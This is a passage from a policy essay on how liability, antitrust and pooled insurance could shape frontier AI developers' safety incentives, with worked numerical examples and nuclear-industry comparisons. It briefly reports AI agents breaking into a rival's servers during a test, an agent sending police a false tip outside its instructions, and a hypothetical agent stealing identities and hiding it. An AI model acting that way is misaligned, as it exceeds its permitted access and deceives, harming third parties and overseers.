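Prices would also help show whether an agreement was a cartel. Developers that cut back on research would have more computing power for customers, as they do under Gan's common rule. If they still competed, existing models should become cheaper or users should get more for their money. Rising prices and tighter usage limits would point towards a cartel, unless the computing power had gone into safety research or demand had grown faster than supply. Gan's model doesn't include prices, so it can't be used to estimate how large the effect should be.

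How a company acts before its rivals are bound to slow down is also evidence of its motives. Anthropic says it has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety work. A company interested only in a cartel would have waited for the others. But Anthropic plans to test a waiting period of 14 days, far less than the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants the law to require. A developer that feared losing its lead would choose a shorter period whether it cared about safety or only about profit.

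The most direct evidence is probably in the companies' internal documents. If the subscribers' case goes far enough for their lawyers to see them, the documents may show whether executives discussing a slowdown talked mainly about accidents or about prices and competitors.

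## When bargaining fails, what difference does liability make?

Antitrust law may stop developers from agreeing to slow down, but a court can make one of them pay for harm without their agreement. Liability can therefore work where bargaining fails, but only for losses that the law recognises and the developer can afford to compensate. This excludes much of the harm that developers do to one another.

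### What each rule makes a developer count

Suppose that speeding up adds a chance h of a serious accident that would cost the developer S, other developers C and the public P. With no liability, the developer counts only its own expected loss, hS. If strict liability made it pay for all the losses, it would count h(S + C + P).

Under negligence, a developer that runs the safety tests a court expects owes no damages, unless the court would call its speed careless. If it owes no damages, it counts hS plus the cost of the tests.

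For example, a developer worth $200 billion could earn an extra $3 billion by releasing a model three months early. The early release adds a 1% chance of an accident that would cost the developer $50 billion, other developers $100 billion and the public $500 billion. A court would expect the developer to spend $200 million on tests, but no known test would catch the fault that would cause the accident.

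| Rule | What the developer counts | Amount | Does it release early to earn $3 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | hS | $0.5 billion | Yes |
| Negligence, if speed is not part of the standard | hS plus the tests | $0.7 billion | Yes |
| Strict liability to other developers only | h(S + C) | $1.5 billion | Yes |
| Strict liability to everyone, if it could pay in full | h(S + C + P) | $6.5 billion | No |
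| Strict liability to everyone, with only $200 billion to lose | h × $200 billion | $2 billion | Yes |

Only one of the five rules slows the developer down, and that result assumes the developer can pay $600 billion in damages, three times what it is worth.

### Can a developer be negligent just by going too fast?

The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1980 that negligence controls how carefully people do something but usually not how much of it they do. If a truck driver takes a longer route because the view is nicer, he puts more pedestrians at risk, but few judges would call the detour negligent. Strict liability would make him consider that risk, because he would pay for any accident he caused, even if he drove carefully.

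The law professor Gabriel Weil expects courts to be equally narrow about AI. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), he points out that when an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the driver should have bought a smaller car. Weil thinks courts will similarly ask whether a developer used well-established safety techniques, rather than whether it should have built such a system at all when nobody knew how to make it safe.

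Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, disagrees. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan thinks a jury could find that a company breached its duty of care by releasing a dangerous model. A Pennsylvania court has held that a drug company breaches this duty if it sells a drug it knows is too harmful for anyone to use. A British judge wrote in 1951 that people should not play cricket on a ground if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk. Social custom allows drivers to take the scenic route, but no similar custom allows a company to release a system it cannot control.

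A lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine, suggests how plaintiffs might bring a developer's haste before a jury. According to the complaint, OpenAI brought forward the release of its GPT-4o model to beat Google by one day and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly and that the model had passed. The plaintiffs support their complaint about speed by pointing to missing tests, so a developer that rushed but still ran every standard test would be harder to sue.

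Standard practice also depends on the other developers. Courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety practices as strong evidence of negligence, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). If every developer cuts its testing to keep up, the standard may fall too, although a court can decide that a whole industry is careless.

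Ramakrishnan suggests a law that is one of the few proposals to use liability to counter the race between developers. If a developer caused a catastrophe after leaving out a precaution that at least one comparable developer used, and the precaution might have prevented the catastrophe, the developer would owe extra penalties and its directors would be personally liable. One developer's caution would then put pressure on the rest to match it.

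### A developer can lose only what it has

A developer worth $800 billion that causes a $5 trillion loss can pay at most 16% of it. Its shareholders do not have to make up the difference, so it has no financial reason to care whether the loss is $1 trillion or $5 trillion. Shavell named this the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

In the formula, a developer worth W never counts more than hW, however large C and P are. If the accident also destroys the developer's own business, S already equals W. The threat of damages then adds nothing, because the developer would lose everything even without a lawsuit.

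Ramakrishnan argues that this favours negligence over strict liability. Suppose a developer worth $800 billion can release a model in two ways. Each has a 1% chance of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion with the safer release and $5 trillion with the riskier one, which earns $2 billion more. Under strict liability, the developer expects to lose $8 billion either way, because it can't lose more than it is worth, so it chooses the riskier release. Under negligence, a jury might find that the developer took care if it chose the safer release. If the chance of that is one half, the developer's expected loss from the safer release falls to $4 billion, and the safer release becomes the better choice.

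Another of Ramakrishnan's examples shows both the advantage and its limits. A developer with $5 billion in assets can choose among three safety programmes, or none, to prevent a disaster that would do $200 billion of harm. The last three columns give the cost of each programme plus the damages the developer would expect to pay.

| Programme and its cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to others | Strict liability | Negligence, if courts require the advanced programme | Negligence, if courts require the comprehensive one |
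|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $4 billion | $100m | $100m | $100m |
| Basic, $10m | 1% | $2 billion | $60m | $60m | $60m |
| Advanced, $50m | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75m | $50m | $75m |
| Comprehensive, $200m | 0.1% | $200m | $205m | $200m | $200m |

The comprehensive programme is easily the best for society. Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic one, which costs it $60 million in all. Under a negligence rule, if courts require the advanced programme, the developer complies, because that costs only $50 million and frees it from liability. But if they require the comprehensive one, it chooses the basic programme and accepts the risk of bankruptcy. On these figures, negligence encourages only the advanced programme, whereas Ramakrishnan thinks it would encourage the comprehensive one too.

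None of this applies when the developer can pay. With $800 billion in assets, it would choose the comprehensive programme under strict liability, because it would owe the full $200 billion if things went wrong.

Large claims can also make a developer more reckless. Suppose it has $50 billion in assets and expects to owe $70 billion for an earlier accident. If it plays safe, its owners end up with nothing. If it rushes out a new model with a 20% chance of earning $40 billion, they have a 20% chance of keeping $20 billion, and they are no worse off if the model fails. Ramakrishnan warns that a frontier developer in financial trouble might race harder for this reason.

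Bankruptcy is already an issue among AI companies smaller than the frontier developers. In January 2026, the chatbot company Character.AI settled five lawsuits over harm to young users, and by October it had filed for bankruptcy (Kahn, 2026, *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*). The lawsuits may have had little to do with the bankruptcy, but anyone with a new claim will have to share what is left with the company's other creditors.

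### Losses that rivals cannot recover

Even a rich developer pays only for losses that the law lets others claim, and other developers can claim for only a few kinds of loss.

| Loss to another developer | Can it usually recover? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wrecked servers or a burnt data centre | Yes, if it proves negligence | Everyone must take care not to damage other people's property |
| The cost of investigating a break-in that damaged nothing | Perhaps, under computer-crime laws | Negligence does not normally cover it |
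| Sales lost because a rival's accident frightened customers | No | The loss is purely economic |
| The cost of new rules that follow a rival's accident | No | The loss is purely economic, and a government chose the rules |
| Customers lost to a faster rival | No | Winning customers is not a wrong |

Ramakrishnan gives an example of the second kind. A model repeatedly gets into a company's database and destroys nothing, but the company spends a lot of money finding out what happened and protecting itself. A person who did this might have broken the federal hacking law. Ordinary negligence law gives the company no remedy, so Ramakrishnan wants courts to create a new duty of care whose content comes from the hacking law. Hugging Face would have had a similar difficulty with part of its claim.

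The third and fourth rows follow from the economic loss rule. In negligence, a person can usually claim lost income only if it results from an injury or from damage to property. California's highest court applied the rule unanimously in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). In October 2015, an underground store near Los Angeles began to leak natural gas, and the gas company took four months to stop the leak. About 15,000 people moved out. A taekwondo school, a day-care centre and other local businesses lost their customers and sued. They lost because none of them claimed injury or damage to property.

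Cuéllar accepted that the losses were real and foreseeable, but the difficulty was deciding whose losses to cover. The businesses wanted to include everyone within five miles of the leak, but he saw no good reason to pay a shop 4.9 miles away and not one 5.1 miles away. The businesses' suppliers and employees had lost money too. Courts elsewhere had refused similar claims after a tower partly collapsed in Manhattan and after a flood in downtown Chicago. Federal courts had also refused claims after a chemical spill and an oil spill. They added that companies could hardly insure against such open-ended liability, while each business could insure its own income.

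The rule also has an economic rationale, which goes back to Pigou's canals. The families who left presumably bought petrol and haircuts somewhere else, so part of what the local shops lost went to other shops. When an accident at one AI developer frightens customers, some of their spending will likewise go to its competitors or to other kinds of software. But if people stop using a safe and useful model because a different company's model crashed the power grid, much of that loss is not offset by gains elsewhere, and the rule leaves the careful developer to bear it.

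A court might make an exception for frontier developers, since Cuéllar's worry about where to draw the line seems weaker when there are only a few of them and they are well known. New Jersey allows claims by an identifiable group whose losses the defendant had particular reason to expect, and the leading developers might qualify. But hardly any other state has followed New Jersey, and AI start-ups, cloud companies and chip suppliers would soon ask for the same treatment. Cuéllar expressly left open how far the line-drawing problem applies in "cyberspace", which gives a developer's lawyers in California a limited basis for seeking an exception.

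California's main exception covers people whom a transaction was meant to benefit. For instance, a restaurant could sue its landlord's building contractor for finishing late. Rival developers usually have no such connection, though they could create one by contract.

But covering these losses would give a developer a reason to hide its accidents, because it would owe money for every customer an accident frightened away. Similarly, Cuéllar pointed out that if the gas company had to compensate every business in an evacuated area, it would have a reason to keep the area small and to hide how bad the leak was.

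### What perfect liability between developers would leave

Gan's case without the hazard externality roughly indicates the most that liability between developers could achieve, because each developer in that case acts as though it had to compensate its rivals in full. This is an interpretation, since Gan does not present the case as a liability rule.

On this reading, liability lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 33% in the main case, about 60% of the reduction that a common rule achieves. In the lower-risk case, the share is about 80%. Liability achieves less than a common rule because developers still compete for the lead. A developer that slows down is still less likely to win the commercial prize, and the winner does not have to compensate the losers.

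Weil concedes much the same about real races. He writes for the Institute for Law & AI that when one company's advance makes others hurry, it would be neither fair nor practical to make that company pay for the accidents the others then cause.

If developers also had to pay for public harm, the contest would matter much less. By a rough calculation from Gan's formulas, they would slow to the pace of the common rule if the public loss were ten times everything the three developers had at stake. With businesses worth $100 billion each and a $300 billion prize, that would be a loss of $6 trillion. Each developer would still want to win, but the damages it could expect to pay for the extra risk would outweigh its better chance of winning.

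However, a catastrophe in Gan's model destroys every developer, leaving no company to pay and no rival to collect. A charge could have this effect only if developers had to pay it before the catastrophe.

### Charging for near misses

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He therefore proposes to "pull forward" that liability through punitive damages, which a court adds on top of compensation. If an AI system does a small amount of harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe, the developer would pay for the risk it took as well as for the harm it did. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for developers to expect to pay out about as much as the harm they expect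 to cause.

Suppose a developer's conduct has a 1% chance of causing a small accident that does $10 million of damage, and a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $5 trillion catastrophe after which nobody could collect damages. The catastrophe accounts for $500 million of expected harm. To charge the developer that amount through small accidents alone, a court would have to award $50 billion for each one. A developer worth $800 billion could pay this and would have a strong reason to avoid even small accidents of that kind.

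The award would be 5,000 times the actual damage, which is the proposal's most obvious legal problem. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than about nine times the compensation would be constitutional. Courts also tend to reserve punitive damages for malice or reckless indifference. The right award also depends on the true chance of catastrophe, and would be $500 million if that chance were one in a million. Experts disagree about such risks by more than a factor of a hundred, so two juries hearing the same evidence could reach very different figures.

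The scheme also needs near misses that do enough harm for somebody to sue. In October 2026, Anthropic revealed that one of its research agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. An agent acting outside its instructions is the kind of warning Weil has in mind, but nobody seems to have suffered a loss that a court could compensate. Weil accepts that his approach has trouble with dangers that give no warning.

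His framework would also require developers to carry insurance, and to carry more as their models gain more dangerous capabilities, according to a talk announcement from Harvard College (2026). Insurance would give victims more money to claim. The developer would also have to pay a premium before anything went wrong, and an insurer with billions at risk would want to inspect the developer's safety work. But no insurer could cover a loss of $5 trillion, so there would still be a limit, though a higher one, on how much victims could recover.

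### Strict liability, negligence or contract?

Weil also gives two reasons for strict liability that do not depend on catastrophes. First, legislators cannot agree on how dangerous AI is. They would have to agree before writing detailed safety rules, but not before adopting strict liability, because what developers paid would depend on how much harm their systems turned out to do. Second, developers know more than any regulator about how to reduce the danger, and strict liability gives them a reason to use that knowledge, including by taking precautions that no rule mentions.

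Ramakrishnan mainly objects that developers receive only part of the benefit from their models. Suppose a model that teaches programming is worth $10 million to society, of which the developer earns $2 million. A few users apply what they learn to steal $3 million. The model does more good than harm, but a developer that had to pay for the thefts would lose money and withdraw it. Under negligence, the developer would be liable only if it had been careless. Ramakrishnan adds that a general-purpose model has so many possible misuses that a developer could hardly insure against them all.

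This is a strong objection to making developers pay whenever a person misuses their models. But in The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, Weil treats misuse separately from cases in which the system itself misbehaves. Suppose a user tells an agent to start a profitable business, and the agent decides to steal people's identities and hides what it is doing. Under Rhode Island Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, the developer would be liable if the act would be a legal wrong had a human done it, and if neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended it or could have foreseen it.

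Ramakrishnan supports a weaker version of this. If a model does something clearly unacceptable, such as stealing, the victim should be able to take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness, but the developer could still win by showing that it had taken reasonable care. If an agent breaks into another developer's servers, the two professors therefore disagree only about whether a developer that took reasonable care should be liable. Weil seems to have the better argument, because an internal test that goes wrong gives outsiders little benefit to offset the damage, and the developer knew about the test while the victim did not.

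Dean Ball would rely more on contracts. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he imagines AI systems negotiating terms for each use, with generous cover for a florist and less for a hospital. Developers that took part would be protected from most lawsuits. Failing that, he would accept protection for companies that follow recognised safety practices. Ball thinks liability alone does little to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to ignore such extreme costs. He suggests a collective insurance scheme like the one for American nuclear power.

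Contracts work well between a developer and its customers. They do not obviously help a stranger whose computers an agent attacks, as one of Ball's readers pointed out, although Ball would let the contracts include compensation for third parties. Frontier developers are few enough to sign contracts with one another in advance. But a developer would have little reason to promise compensation for break-ins if it would not otherwise be liable for them, so even these contracts depend on a liability rule.

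David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, wants liability instead of regulation. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for an antitrust waiver and for an approval process that would replace product liability. He thought product liability and market pressure were enough to discipline them, according to Constantin (2026), *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

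Product liability is poorly suited to harm between developers because it applies to things that companies sell. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before anyone had bought anything. Product liability also doesn't change the competition for the lead. In Gan's model, a developer that slows down alone makes itself poorer and its rivals much richer, though Sacks is right that any developer may do so.

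Weil (2024) also wants liability to be the main way of governing AI. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* is a reply to van der Merwe and colleagues, who had called liability a useful supplement to regulation. One advantage they listed was that companies find it harder to influence many courts than a single agency.

Ramakrishnan wants regulation as well, mainly because liability can discourage developers from looking for danger. A company that studies a risk and writes down what it finds may be creating evidence for people who later sue it. Strict liability would solve only part of this problem, because proof that the company knew about the risk could still lead to punitive damages. The problem is unusually serious for frontier AI because most of the people who understand the risks work for the developers. After Anthropic's disclosure in October, the White House told frontier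 companies to report all such incidents immediately. Unlike a court hearing a claim for damages, a regulator can demand reports before anybody has been hurt.

Kahn reports other doubts about strict liability. It could discourage companies from publishing open models, since they cannot control what people do with a copy. It might also lead AI companies to enter their customers' lines of business, presumably because a developer that has to pay for a customer's mistakes may prefer to do the work itself.

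### The law in December 2026

The European Union will have the strictest general rules. From 9 December 2026, its revised Product Liability Directive will treat software, including AI, as a product. An injured person will have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. The rules cover products that reach the market after that date and exempt open-source software supplied outside a business. They will do little for a rival developer, because only individuals can claim, and not for damage to property they use purely for work. In February 2025, the European Commission gave up on a separate AI liability law.

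In the United States, negligence is the only kind of liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Product liability depends on whether software is a product or a service, which state courts have not settled. Courts could also hold developers strictly liable by treating frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite. Law professor Ryan Calo thinks this unlikely as long as judges regard AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*.

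Legislators have proposed changes in both directions.

| Measure | What it does or would do |
|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (US Senate, 2025) | Let people sue AI developers in a federal claim modelled on product liability |
| Senate Bill 358 (Rhode Island, 2025) | Make developers strictly liable for some wrongful acts by their systems |
| Senate Bill 243 (California, in force) | Lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots |
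| Assembly Bill 316 (California, in force) | Stops defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy |
| RISE Act (US Senate, 2025) | Shield developers from some claims when professionals use their tools, if the developers publish details of their models |
| Moratorium on state AI rules (US House, 2025) | Block many state AI laws for ten years |

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. Weil had objected that the moratorium would end the states' attempts to hold developers responsible without replacing them.

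The chatbot bills protect users, and few of the others seem to have been written with rival developers in mind. Rhode Island's bill could help a rival, since breaking into a company's computers and damaging them would be a legal wrong if a person did it. Governments may act before any rival does. By August, more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the Hugging Face breach, which suggests they were considering claims under consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime laws.

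## How could liability be divided among developers?

An accident may involve more than one developer. For example, one company might publish a model, a second might retrain it, and the retrained model might cause harm while working with a third company's agents. Even when only one developer is at fault, the damages can exceed what it is able to pay. In both cases, liability rules must determine how much of the loss the other developers pay for and how much the victims bear.

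### Four rules

The simplest rule, own-share liability, makes each developer pay only for the part of the loss that it caused. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount from any one developer, which can then try to recover the others' shares. The difference matters most when a developer is bankrupt. If two developers each cause half of a $100 million loss and one has no money, the victim gets $50 million under own-share liability and $100 million under joint and several liability.

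Kornhauser (2013), in *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability*, matches own-share liability and joint and several liability to different kinds of harm. If two developers' agents wreck different servers, own-share liability makes each developer bear the cost of its own conduct. If both developers' carelessness contributed to a single failure and the harm can't be divided between them, joint and several liability comes closer to making each bear that cost.

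Market-share liability is for victims who can't tell who harmed them. California's highest court adopted it in 1980 for women who said they had developed tumours because their mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy. Many companies had made DES, and decades later the women could not find out whose pills their mothers had taken. The court let them collect from each maker in proportion to its sales, unless the maker could prove that its pills had not caused the harm.

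Hugging Face was in a similar position in the days before OpenAI came forward. But sales are a poor guide to which developer is running dangerous tests, and AI models are much less alike than pills. Dividing liability by market share also gives developers little reason to take care, because a developer with 20% of the market that prevents $10 million of harm saves only $2 million in damages.

The fourth rule is a pool, in which developers that had no part in the accident pay what the responsible one cannot.

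The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model bill for US states that would impose joint and several liability. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) covers disasters such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage. Everyone in the "chain of development" would be strictly liable for the whole loss, including the developer of the base model, any developer that substantially retrained it and any that released its weights. A developer that paid could then recover money from the others according to how much each had contributed.

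The bill would cancel contracts that push the cost onto customers, but it would let frontier developers indemnify one another, so they could still bargain over who ultimately pays. It would not require insurance or create a shared pool of money. If everyone in the chain went bankrupt, victims would go without whatever those companies couldn't pay, and a rival outside the chain would owe nothing.

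### Can one bankruptcy lead to another?

In *Joint Tortfeasors* (1998), Kornhauser and Revesz summarise a model from their 1989 and 1990 papers, in which two companies dump waste in the same landfill and the damage from a leak rises faster than the amount of waste. For example, the damage might equal the square of the total tonnage. If each company dumps 10 tonnes, the damage is 400. If one dumps 11 tonnes instead, the damage is 441. When they split the bill by weight, that company's share rises from 200 to 231, and the other's rises from 200 to 210 although it dumped no more than before.

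Strict liability therefore leads to too much dumping even when both companies can pay, however the law divides the damages. Two developers that release agents into the same networks could have this problem if the agents are more dangerous together than apart. Negligence combined with joint and several liability solves the problem. If courts consider 10 tonnes reasonable, the company that dumps 11 is the only negligent one and owes the whole extra 41. Under own-share liability, it would owe only about 21.

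Insolvency complicates the choice of how to divide liability. Suppose developers A and B would each cause half of a $100 million loss, and A is already bankrupt. B can buy a precaution that would cut the whole loss to $60 million.

| B's wealth | What B would pay under own-share liability | What B would pay under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| $200m | $50m without the precaution, $30m with it | $100m without the precaution, $60m with it |
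| $60m | $50m without the precaution, $30m with it | Everything it has, with or without the precaution |

If the chance of an accident is one half, the precaution prevents $20 million of expected loss. At a cost of $15 million it is worth buying, but only a rich B under joint and several liability will buy it. At $8 million, both the rich B and the poor B will buy it under own-share liability, but only the rich B will under joint and several liability, because the poor B would lose everything anyway.

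Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect, because one company's insolvency leads the other to behave as if it were insolvent too. They conclude that neither rule is always better. The leading developers are rich enough for joint and several liability to work well for a loss the size of the Hugging Face break-in. But if the loss were in the trillions, making one developer pay the whole loss could leave it with no reason to take care.

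Joint and several liability can also get in the way of a settlement. Take a victim with a $100 million claim against two solvent developers and an even, independent chance of beating each. It collects in full if it beats either one, so it expects $75 million, or $37.5 million from each. But if one developer settles for that amount, the other faces an even chance of owing the remaining $62.5 million, which is an expected loss of only $31.25 million. Each would rather let the other settle first. (If the two cases are certain to be won or lost together, the effect can reverse, and joint liability encourages settlement.)

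### Making rivals pay the rest

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Ben Gil Friedman, then a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed a pool for AI. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of the damage, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest.

Friedman borrows from two existing schemes. State guaranty associations pay claims when an insurance company fails, and the surviving insurers bear the cost. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) protects bank deposits and charges banks based partly on how risky they are. Friedman would likewise divide the unpaid part of a loss among AI developers according to risk, estimated from factors such as their computing power, model size and AI revenue.

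Suppose developer A is worth $400 billion and has a 1% chance each year of causing the public a loss of $1,000 billion. A can pay $400 billion of that loss. The formula divides the other $600 billion among its three rivals, with B owing $300 billion, C $200 billion and D $100 billion.

| Who bears the loss | Expected yearly cost without the pool | Expected yearly cost with the pool |
|---|---|---|
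| A | $4bn | $4bn |
| B | $0 | $3bn |
| C | $0 | $2bn |
| D | $0 | $1bn |
| The public | $6bn | $0 |

The pool turns $6 billion a year of public harm into a cost that A imposes on B, C and D, who together would gain up to $6 billion a year from preventing the accident. It does not make A more careful by itself, because A's own expected cost is still $4 billion. But it gives the developers a reason to bargain over the public's loss, which they had no reason to do in the earlier examples because they did not owe it.

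If removing the danger cost $5 billion a year, A would not pay for it alone, because it would save only $4 billion. Its rivals could pay the other $1 billion, and B has enough at stake to pay all of that itself. If the precaution cost $8 billion, A would need $4 billion from its rivals. B would not pay that much alone, so at least two rivals would have to contribute, and each would be tempted to free-ride. The precaution would still be worth buying at any price up to $10 billion.

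This works only if the rivals know about the danger and can check that A has dealt with it. If they can't see what A is doing internally, or can't agree on who pays, they owe more money after a disaster and A behaves as before.

Friedman thinks developers would find ways to cooperate. They might insure one another through a mutual company, as many large American law firms do, and charge safer members less. They would also have a reason to share safety tools. At present D gains little by giving A a tool that removes the danger, but with the pool D would save $1 billion a year.

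Developers might be more reckless if their rivals have to pay. Friedman's main answer is that the pool should pay nothing until the responsible developer has used up everything it has. A loses its whole $400 billion either way, so it has no less reason to be careful than it has now. He adds that current law already lets a judgment-proof developer leave the public with part of the losses it causes. The pool would move those losses to its rivals, which can put pressure on it.

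If the pool started to pay once A had lost $250 billion, A's expected yearly cost would drop from $4 billion to $2.5 billion. Friedman suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans that A must repay, and denying A government grants. He would allow exceptions, for instance if the failing developer were close to a safety breakthrough or if a worse company might buy its assets, but these would weaken his proposal.

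Even under the strict version, A's owners can reduce what A stands to lose by taking money out before anything goes wrong. If A had paid its shareholders $300 billion in dividends, it would have only $100 billion left to lose, and its rivals would owe $900 billion. Kornhauser and Revesz exclude this by assumption in their model. A real pool would probably need minimum capital rules for developers, like those for banks.

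The pool also depends on courts holding developers liable, as Friedman acknowledges. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, similarly think insurance will probably not work without liability.

### What nuclear power plants owe one another

The American nuclear industry has pooled liability for decades under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the figures as of July 2025. Each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of every reactor in the country share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion across the 95 reactors in the pool. Private insurance and a further charge of up to 5% bring the total to just over $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about any damage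 beyond that.

A $5 billion accident would cost about $47 million per reactor, including reactors thousands of miles away. A $50 billion accident would exhaust the pool and leave roughly $34 billion for Congress or the victims to cover. The Act caps what the industry owes, whereas Friedman's basic rule would make rivals cover the whole excess. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) regard such a cap as a useful reward that might persuade AI developers to document their safety work thoroughly and submit it for federal certification.

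Price-Anderson also charges every reactor the same amount, however well its owner runs it. Dubin and Rothwell, in *Preparing for the Improbable*, found that premiums based on each reactor's riskiness would make reactors safer than equal payments would. This supports Friedman's choice to base shares on risk.

The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Private insurers had $140 million available, so the shared part of the scheme was not used. Even so, owners of nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year and began to inspect one another's plants. By 2010, INPO's teams of about 20 people, many on loan from other power companies, visited every site once every two years and graded it from 1 to 5. Once a year, INPO's president privately read out the grades to all the chief executives together,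 and anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain why on the spot.

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* uses more than a hundred interviews to describe how poor safety was before the accident and how INPO helped change it. The title echoes a speech by the head of Detroit Edison, who told his fellow executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, quote the speech and explain that executives feared one serious accident could lead the government to close every nuclear plant, since electricity can come from other sources.

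Nuclear power seems to show that companies will police one another when they have enough to lose together, but it is weaker evidence that a liability pool is the way to get them to do it. The blogger Devanney credits the pool, arguing that Three Mile Island made plant owners realise that Price-Anderson had turned them into one another's insurers. But no other owner had to pay anything for that accident, and owners were surely more afraid of losing their plants than of sharing a bill.

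INPO also had help from the mutual company that insures the plants' own buildings, which gave discounts for good grades, and from the NRC, which shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania when INPO was dissatisfied with it. Operators there had slept on the job. An industry panel then criticised the owner's recovery plan so harshly that several executives lost their posts. Because every plant belonged to INPO and the NRC tightened its own rules after 1979, it is hard to tell how much of the later improvement came from the peer inspections.

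### Did competition make the plants less safe?

The plants' owners had little reason to compete in those years, because regulators set their prices. That changed from the late 1990s, when many states opened their electricity markets and utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that stayed with price-regulated utilities. If shutdowns fell from ten to six at the first group and from ten to eight at the second, this method would attribute two fewer shutdowns to the sale. Hausman found fewer malfunctions that forced unplanned changes in power, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and less radiation exposure for workers. The sold reactors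 also ran more. Other research estimated that their output rose by 10 percentage points, or over 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

Hausman thinks safety improved because a plant's owner in a competitive market loses revenue when the plant has to shut down. She warns that the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare, that nobody can directly measure the risk of a meltdown, and that the result depends on a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant.

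A later reanalysis, *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected problems in the data on emergency shutdowns and found much smaller effects. When 2008 and 2009 were excluded, the effect on shutdowns was no longer statistically significant. The safest conclusion is that competition did not visibly harm safety and may not have improved it. Both groups of reactors were in the Price-Anderson pool and under INPO inspection throughout, so comparing them can't show what effect the pool or the inspections had.

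Nuclear plants also rarely compete to be first. They sell identical electricity, and none wins a lasting market position by starting up a month early. A frontier developer might win one by releasing a model early. In the example of the pool, suppose A's danger comes from an early release that would earn it $15 billion a year. After bearing $4 billion of the expected loss itself, A would still be $11 billion ahead. Its rivals would avoid only $6 billion a year of expected liability if A delayed, which is too little to pay A to do so. If the $15 billion came from their own customers, they could afford to offer A more, but they would then be paying mainly to keep those customers, which antitrust law is meant to prevent.

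Inspection would also be harder among AI developers than among nuclear plants. An engineer visiting from another power company learns little that could help that company take the plant's customers, while an engineer from a rival AI developer might see an unreleased model. Independent evaluators such as METR could inspect developers instead, though they would have less at stake than rivals who shared the liability. The NRC also had the power to order Peach Bottom to close. The AI Kill Switch Act would create a similar power over AI developers, but it is still a bill.

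### Paying for someone else's accident

A pool makes careful developers pay for reckless ones, and joint and several liability can do the same. Kornhauser and Revesz describe a $100 claim against two companies, one a quarter at fault and the other three-quarters, where the victim has an independent 50% chance of winning against each. The company with three times as much fault expects to pay only about $44, compared with about $31 for the other.

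Risk-based shares help only if the formula measures risk. Computing power, model size and revenue mostly measure a developer's size. A developer that doubled its safety testing would use more computing power, so its share could rise. The FDIC can at least look at a bank's loans and capital, but no one has an equally good measure of how likely a developer is to lose control of its agents.

Trout (2024) proposes charging the developer that creates the risk. The government would cover losses too large to insure and charge each developer a fee based on that developer's riskiness. Experts, including people at the developers, would estimate the risk under a scoring method designed to reward honest answers. In the example, A would pay about $6 billion a year for the losses it could not cover. Halving the danger would save A $3 billion in fees and $2 billion in expected damages, which equals society's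 full gain of $5 billion. Rivals would not have to inspect A or pay it.

A fee based on estimated risk would give developers better incentives than a pool would. But experts disagree enormously about these risks, and a fee based on a wrong estimate would mislead everyone. Developers in a pool have their own money at stake and may know more about a rival's risks than the experts do, but only if that rival gives them access.

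### Small developers and outsiders

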